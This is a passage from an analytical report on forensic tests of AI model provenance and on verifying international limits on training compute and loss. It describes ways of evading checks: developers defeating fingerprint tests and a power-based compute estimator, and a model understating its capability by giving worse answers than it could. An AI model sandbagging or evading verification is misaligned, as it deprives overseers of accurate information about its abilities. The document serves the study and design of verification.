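Size estimates have a similar problem. Nikolić calibrated his formula on dense open models, then applied it to 21 closed models whose designs he didn't know. He limits the method to general-purpose models because heavy training on a specialty, such as programming, can make a model forget literature and so appear smaller than it is.

If closed developers all differ from open ones in the same way, every estimate will be wrong in the same direction. Testing more closed models would only make the investigator more confident in a biased result, because the error would not average out. A few disclosed sizes or confirmed cases of descent among closed models would be more useful than data from hundreds of additional open models.

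### Choices made after seeing the results

Suppose an investigator tries 20 independent versions of a test, each with a false positive rate of 5%, and reports only one that flags the suspect. An innocent model has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of being flagged at least once. The likelihood ratio for at least one flag is therefore at most 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, but a reader who saw only the reported test would infer a ratio of 17.

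This can happen without intent to mislead. An investigator might reword the prompts because the first set "didn't work", or replace a control model that looked too similar to the suspect. Reasonable scoring choices alone changed the memory test's estimate for GPT-5.5 more than fivefold.

Searching through many possible parents also produces false matches. An investigator who compares a model with 50 candidates, none of them its parent, at a false positive rate of 5% should expect 2.5 false matches. SWGDAM, a working group on forensic DNA analysis, excludes database searches from its guidelines, so investigators shouldn't simply reuse a likelihood ratio calculated for one named suspect when they have found the suspect by searching.

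A guarantee against errors may also cover the wrong kind of error. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods because they "lack provable error control". Their procedure repeatedly picks the candidate most similar to the suspect model until the remaining candidates are statistically indistinguishable. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both in 96% of cases and returned 2.1 models on average.

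This is a good result, but its 95% guarantee is for finding all the true ancestors. It doesn't limit the chance of including a model that isn't an ancestor, such as one trained on similar data. Qiu and colleagues say provenance tools are typically used as a first screen before more resource-intensive checks, such as manual examination by experts.

*SELF* (2025) warns that, with some fingerprints calculated from a model's weights, a dishonest accuser can make unrelated models look similar by choosing the inputs.

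The remedy is to set the prompts, controls and threshold before querying the suspect model, and to disclose every test. The Forensic Science Regulator similarly recommends that experts assign probabilities to the possible findings before the examination, and that they not see information irrelevant to their task. A second expert's review is more valuable if that expert doesn't know the first one's opinion. In a model investigation, a colleague could run the test on several unlabelled models, only one of which is the suspect.

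Under another SWGDAM rule, a laboratory that calculates several likelihood ratios using different reference populations, but reports only one, should generally report the lowest. The same rule would suit model tests in which the result depends on which control models are used.

### Tests that share a cause

Accusers often present several positive results together, but the likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the tests' errors are independent. Two independent tests with a ratio of 17 each have a combined ratio of 17 × 17 = 289, which raises a prior probability of 2% to 86%. If the second test instead flags half of the innocent models that the first one flagged, and 85% of the derived models that the first one flagged, it adds a ratio of only 0.85 / 0.5 = 1.7. The combined ratio is then 29, which raises the probability to only 37%.

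Errors of this kind are likely because similar training data can affect a model's next words, factual mistakes and style at once. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true derivative. Three similarity tests on such a pair could all be positive because of the similar data, even though neither model was derived from the other.

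The Forensic Science Regulator warns that treating related findings as independent can lead to "double-counting". Nikolić's pairwise size test avoids this by treating each book as a single unit.

Combining different kinds of evidence usually works better than relying on one. Records of who queried a model and a test based on a random secret, such as the order of a developer's training data, are rarely wrong for the same reason. Training on similar public data could make two models' answers alike, but it wouldn't create thousands of requests from a rival's accounts or make one model match the other developer's random training order.

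### Developers who hide the evidence

Most published error rates rest on the assumption that the developer under investigation isn't hiding anything. Nikolić and colleagues mainly evaluated their provenance test against a "non-adaptive adversary", who doesn't know the tester's strategy. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has "adapted" the suspect model to evade Stemma. Nikolić assumes the developer is "not intentionally attempting to hide or distort the signals" of size. Sun and colleagues consider attempts to remove their fingerprint, but only by someone who doesn't know the secret structures.

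A test that still works after ordinary fine-tuning can fail against deliberate evasion. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports a 100% success rate in evading one scheme that uses planted fingerprints.

For tests of descent or copying, concealment mainly causes missed cases. In the screening example, a derived model passes the test 15% of the time and an independent one 95% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.16 and lowers the probability that the model is derived from 2% to 0.3%. If evasion reduced recall to 20%, a derived model would pass 80% of the time. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.84 and lower the probability only from 2% to 1.7%. Passing is therefore weak evidence of innocence when the developer has the motive and skill to evade the test.

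A positive result is more reliable when its false positive rate is the probability that an unrelated model matches a randomly chosen secret. Even with recall of only 20%, a false positive rate of one in a million would give a likelihood ratio of 200,000, ignoring laboratory mistakes and forged evidence. Concealment lowers recall, but it doesn't make such a chance match more likely.

Size and capability are easier to understate than to exaggerate. A model can refuse to answer, give worse answers than it could, or avoid reciting famous texts. It is harder to make a small model produce thousands of obscure facts it never stored.

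A provider could raise a model's score by secretly looking up answers or using a larger model, and Nikolić warns that hidden reasoning before each answer could raise it too. A provider can also disguise a model's width. But for methods based on memory or skill, a lower bound on size generally withstands concealment better than an upper bound. A high score shows that the service as a whole has the ability, while a low score could come from a small model or from a provider holding a larger one back.

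A provider's refusal to return log-probabilities is not good evidence of concealment, because innocent developers also have a commercial reason to withhold them.

### From a lead to a sanction

How strong the evidence must be depends on how an investigator will use it. The table shows what is required to reach three levels of confidence at 85% recall. The confidence levels are illustrative, since courts don't generally set numerical thresholds.

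| Confidence wanted | LR needed from a 2% prior | Highest false positive rate | LR needed from a 50% prior | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 1.7% | 1 | 85% |
| 95% | 931 | 0.09% | 19 | 4.5% |
| 99% | 4,851 | 0.018% | 99 | 0.86% |

A lead can rest on weak evidence. In the screening example, the investigator could examine about 13 flagged models instead of all 200 and still find most of the derived ones. The Forensic Science Regulator calls such work investigative, because it suggests explanations without measuring how strongly the evidence supports them. Experts who want to tell a court how strong the evidence is need evaluative work, which compares at least two competing explanations.

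A public accusation needs stronger evidence, because it can damage a company before anyone checks it. Even at 95% confidence, one accusation in twenty would be false. No forensic standard covers accusations in a press release or blog post, but the rules for experts are a sensible minimum. The Regulator advises experts not to call findings "consistent with" an accusation when the accused has given no account, since the findings may fit innocence equally well. The expert can suggest an innocent explanation, for example that a developer collected another model's answers from public websites, but must make clear that the accused didn't offer it.

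Courts examine the method itself. Criminal courts in England and Wales admit expert opinion if it is relevant, the court needs it, the witness is competent and the opinion is sufficiently reliable. ISO's international standard *Forensic sciences* (2025) includes requirements for opinions based on statistical models, so it would cover many of these tests. Membership inference on an ordinary document would probably fail the courts' reliability requirement, given the objections of Zhang and colleagues (a different group from Stemma's developers).

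Forensic scales are also stricter than 95% confidence might suggest. On SWGDAM's scale, a likelihood ratio of 17 gives "limited support", 931 gives "moderate support", and "very strong support" starts at one million. The Regulator considers a ratio above 1,000 unlikely for a single observation without a relevant, high-quality dataset. If a disputed probability rests on unpublished data, the other side's expert should be able to inspect the data. AI companies may find this hard to accept if their case depends on customer logs or a secret watermark key.

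Even a strong match may not settle the legal question. The Regulator distinguishes between the source of a trace, the activity that left it, and the offence. A watermark test, for example, concerns only the source of a model's training text. Whether the developer collected that text deliberately is a question about activity, which may need account records or witnesses. The court decides whether doing so broke a contract or a law.

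A government sanction can do as much harm as a court judgment, and officials may rely on intelligence that the accused company never sees. The company can't then ask how many tests the investigators tried or which control models they used. These are good reasons to require evidence at least as strong as a court would require, and to have independent experts examine the material that stays secret. Stemma's developers warn against basing enforcement on its scores alone, and recommend considering them alongside licences and development records.

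## Verifying international agreements

Disputes over secret evidence would be harder to settle between governments, because rival countries rarely accept the same court. Countries that agree to limit AI therefore need verification methods that all sides accept in advance. How much a model's outputs could contribute to verification depends on what the agreement limits.

If an agreement limits capability, a model's outputs are direct evidence. For example, if a treaty banned models that can break into well-defended computer networks and a public model did so in a test, inspectors would not need to know how its developer had trained it. If the agreement limits training compute, outputs give only a rough estimate. Pretraining loss is even harder to estimate, because public services rarely return the probabilities needed to measure it. An agreement could also forbid one party from copying or distilling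 another's models. Outputs can be strong evidence of a violation if the model's owner prepared a secret test in advance, but otherwise they are much weaker evidence.

### Thresholds and diplomacy

The EU's compute threshold triggers duties rather than a ban. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and officials can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

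*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using training compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises against tying a number of operations to a fixed level of ability, because better algorithms keep changing how much ability a given amount of compute produces.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. Several proposals for international agreements also define a frontier model partly or entirely by training FLOP. Existing laws rely on developers to report their own figures, but rivals who sign a treaty can't assume that every party will report honestly.

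No international agreement yet limits AI training. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump and six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump also turned down calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

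Others have kept pressing for an agreement. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that includes independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

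### Why outputs can't enforce a compute limit

Outsiders can't query a model that its developer keeps secret, so no test of outputs can show that a country has no undeclared models. This is the most serious objection to verifying treaties with such tests, because a government that meant to break a treaty would have little reason to offer the forbidden model to the public.

Outputs also come too late for a treaty that limits training, which is meant to stop a large run before it finishes. There is nothing to query until the developer has a working model. One advantage of compute, according to Erben and colleagues, is that developers can estimate it before training begins. They propose that EU providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining.

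A developer can release some models to the public and withhold its best one. In November 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored about seven points higher on the company's capability index than its released Claude Fable 5.2. If the index has a similar scale to the public version, that gap is about five months of progress at the recent rate. No treaty applied to Anthropic, but an inspector who tested only the released models would have missed the internal one.

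Compute estimates are also too imprecise to settle most disputes. The earlier estimate for GPT-5.5, based on its apparent size and assumptions about its training data, runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range is entirely above the EU threshold, but it includes values both below and above 10²⁶. With this much error and no other information, the central estimate would have to be about 6 times a limit for 95% confidence in a breach, and about 14 times for 99%. Outputs might reveal that a party had trained a frontier model despite a treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they couldn't reveal that it had exceeded the limit by only 50%.

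Even when a developer fully discloses its training figures, it can be unclear whether a model exceeds a legal compute threshold. DeepSeek has published the figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the standard formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its pretraining, 3% below the EU threshold. Including the compute for attention and reinforcement learning would probably put it over. The answer depends on which compute the law counts, and querying the model can't reveal that.

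### Capability without the compute

Distillation lets a developer get some of the benefit of a large training run without doing one. In the earlier example, a student model took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the teacher and its base model had taken another 5 × 10²⁵. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would permit the student if it counted only the student's own training run.

Erben and colleagues recommend including, by default, all computation that contributes directly to a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. A regulator could use such a rule to count the teacher's compute when a company distills its own models, since the company has records of both runs. But if the teacher belongs to a foreign rival, the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took. A rule that added the teacher's full compute to every student would also cover small models whose developers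 had used only a few thousand of the teacher's answers, or had collected them from the web by accident. Negotiators would need to decide how much distillation counts, and the amount is seldom clear from outputs alone.

Reusing open weights creates a similar gap. A company that downloaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro and trained it further would need only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to bring the combined total to 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues suggest that a company improving another's model should notify the authorities when the combined training compute will exceed the threshold. Enforcing this requires knowing which model the company started from, and the tests of descent described earlier could help if the company concealed it.

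Some capability also comes from compute that a training limit doesn't cover. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that AI laws rest largely on the assumption that models become more capable through larger pretraining runs, while companies increasingly have their models reason for longer when they answer. Two countries could train identical models within the limit, and the one with more chips to run its model could still get better results.

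Better algorithms may be an even bigger problem. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, backslashN called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would make algorithmic advances public, assuming that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers expected, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. A reply concludes that secret projects would be easier, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long.

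Vladimir Nesov answered that the effect of a compute limit depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Suppose Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods discovered since then are three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would prevent that for now. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, training an equally capable model would take only 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months. A treaty would have to either lower its limit regularly, which would mean monitoring smaller and smaller clusters, or keep new algorithms from spreading.

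### What outputs can add

Inspectors could use outputs to check whether a public service runs the model its developer declared. They would first examine the training records and keep a sealed copy of the trained model's weights. Later they would run the copy at a secure site, send the same prompts to it and to the public service, and compare the replies with a model equality test. Without this comparison, a developer could show inspectors the records of a small model and serve a larger one.

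Inspectors should use ordinary customer accounts, since a provider that recognized them could send their requests to the declared model and everyone else's to another. Even then, passing the test would be better evidence that the provider hadn't substituted another model than that it hadn't lightly fine-tuned the declared one, because text-based tests sometimes miss light fine-tuning.

A model's outputs could also show that its developer's declaration is inaccurate. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating compute from benchmark results to spot-check models that developers report as clearly below the threshold.

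A developer might declare 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that scores as well as others trained with 10²⁶. Two years of average progress in algorithms would explain a factor of 36 in this 100-fold gap, and distillation could explain the rest. The mismatch therefore justifies asking for the training records, but it is too weak a basis for announcing a violation. Inspectors who treated every such model as a breach would punish the most efficient developers.

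A mismatch in size is harder to explain away. Suppose the developer declares 200 billion parameters, but Li's memory test gives an estimate of 1.6 trillion, with a 90% band that starts at about 500 billion. Models of a given size have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts, so better algorithms are a less likely explanation. The service might be secretly looking up answers, but the inspectors could rule this out by testing the sealed weights without a network connection.

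The third use is tracing stolen weights. A country that had agreed to stop training could still gain a great deal by stealing another country's best model, and checking compliance with compute limits would not reveal the theft. If the thief offered the model through a service, the original owner could query it for planted fingerprints or for traces of the original training order. These tests have false positive rates low enough to support a serious accusation. To convince a rival government, the owner should deposit the secret prompts or the training order with a neutral body before any theft. The owner could not run these tests if the thief kept the model for internal use.

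### Measuring chips and checking records

Most verification proposals focus on the chips, electricity, data centers and records involved in training. Erben and colleagues distinguish between a developer who understates the compute used in a declared run and one who never declares the run.

For declared runs, they suggest comparing estimates made in different ways. Developers would report one estimate based on parameters and data, usually 6 × N × D, and another based on hardware:

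C ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × time in seconds

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days at 40% of its peak. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Regulators could make a third estimate from the energy used in training.

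Checking whether a developer's reported figures agree with each other would be easy to introduce in the EU, where regulators can already demand the information. However, a careful developer could falsify the figures so that they agree. A memory test would be useful here despite its low precision, because it estimates the parameter count without relying on the developer's paperwork.

Cloud companies bill for chip use, so they can supply independent records of which customers rented tens of thousands of connected chips and for how long. Those records give an upper limit for the size of a customer's training run. But a developer could split a run among several cloud companies, and the records are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments.

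To find undeclared runs, regulators could require cloud companies to verify the identity of large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They could also map large clusters using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy use. The US executive order of 2023 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second. The 10,000-chip cluster in the example has a tenth of that capacity but could train a model past the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. A treaty with the same limit would therefore need to track much smaller clusters than the order did.

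Erben and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, who could reveal both kinds of violation. The most thorough proposal would have chips log their own activity for inspectors to examine. The technology wasn't available when they wrote in 2025, and the proposal would require cooperation from governments, chipmakers and cloud companies around the world.

A recent experiment tested whether inspectors could measure compute from the hardware without seeing the developer's code. The researcher ran simulated language-model training on two Nvidia V100 chips, an older type, and recorded their power draw, memory activity and the traffic between them. Power turned out to be the most useful signal. In simplified form, the estimate is

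FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − overhead power × time) / energy per operation

Suppose a job uses 500,000 joules above the idle level in 1,000 seconds, with an overhead of 100 watts. That leaves 400,000 joules for computing. If a trillion operations take 5 joules, the job performed about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The experiment covered 88 model designs, two-thirds of them for calibration and the rest for testing. A linear formula based on power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding the memory and traffic readings to the formula raised the error to 15.1%, but a small neural network using all three signals reduced it to 10.4%.

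The researcher then tried to fool the estimator, using only tricks that at most doubled the chip time needed. Capping the chips' power made no difference. The most effective trick was to process unusually large batches of text at once. Under the strongest strategy, the median error rose to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimator underestimated the compute by 41%. The neural network version, the most accurate on runs without these tricks, was also the easiest to fool.

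An error of 41% would let a cheater train with about 1.7 times the permitted compute, far less than the factor of 6 for an estimate from model size and data. But three pauses of six seconds each caused the program that detects when jobs start and end to record one training run as four separate jobs. If the limit applied to each run, a developer could stay under it by pausing often enough. Inspectors could instead add up all the computation on a cluster over months, but they would then have to separate training from serving customers.

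The test also falls well short of real conditions. Frontier training uses thousands of newer chips, and the same person designed both the estimator and the attacks. Inspectors would also need trustworthy power readings, since the experiment didn't let the cheater tamper with them.

| Method | What inspectors need | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a public service | An ordinary account | Abilities, and whether the service matches a declared model | Misses secret models |
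| Comparing reported estimates | Training records | Inconsistent declarations | The developer supplies the figures |
| Cloud company records | Billing and usage data | An upper limit on a customer's run | Split runs and foreign data centers |
| Mapping clusters | Chip sales, satellite images and energy data | Sites that could hold undeclared runs | Doesn't show what the chips are doing |
| Measuring power on site | Trusted sensors on the chips | Compute, to within tens of percent in one small test | Untested at frontier scale |

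The methods make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Satellite images can reveal a cluster that offers no public service, and power meters can show roughly how much computing it does. Queries can then show whether the model a company sells is the one it trained there.

### Limits based on loss

A treaty could avoid some problems with compute by limiting how well a model predicts text. Pachocki's November 22 post proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

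A limit in that range would begin to matter almost at once, because OpenAI's released models are close to it. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and if loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, as it has since February 2026, OpenAI would reach the range in about five to six months.

Pachocki addressed developers rather than governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the proposal to the White House accord, in which companies agreed to establish safety standards. thezvi also quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better basis for pacing than compute. A developer that finds a better algorithm can keep improving its models under a compute limit, but would reach a loss limit sooner.

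Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses in response, but he objected to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his three reasons.

Loss doesn't capture improvements from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Developers could also easily raise their measured loss by adjusting how they train, without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

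*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another concern from Anthropic's response, that companies could use the time gained to find better training methods.

The second objection is the most damaging for a treaty because a government that wanted to cheat would use any easy way of raising its reported loss, whereas companies that wanted to cooperate could accept an imperfect measure and correct it over time. The objection about reinforcement learning is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which combines loss with other measurements. Kaplan similarly recommends tracking loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

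### Could an outsider check a loss limit?

An inspector can't do this through the public interfaces of today's leading models, because those interfaces don't return the probability of every token in a text the inspector supplies.

Even with complete probabilities, the inspector would be measuring the wrong model, because loss limits apply to the base model and customers use a version that has had further training. That training often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the public version would tend to have a higher loss than its base. A measurement well below the limit would be a sign of a breach, but one above it wouldn't show compliance.

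Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them appear closer to any fixed limit. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-character passage into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another divides it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.60. Both have a total loss of 180, or 0.18 per character, so they predict the passage equally well even though the second model's loss per token is a third lower. A treaty could solve this by setting the limit on loss per character.

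Choosing the test text is harder. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without that text. If OpenAI published it, developers could train on it. If inspectors sent a secret text to a public service, the provider would have a copy. Inspectors would therefore need new text of similar difficulty for each test. Small differences in difficulty would matter, because the lowest figure OpenAI has published for a released model is only about 9% above the upper end of Pachocki's range.

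Inspectors inside the company could avoid most of these obstacles by running the base model on a text they control, on computers with no outside connection. They could then report only whether the loss was above the limit. Such access is beginning to exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as how the company allocates its compute.

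Countries signing a treaty would have to give a rival's inspectors similar access, or find a neutral body that both sides trusted. Trump's refusal to work with China on AI safety makes either arrangement unlikely for now.
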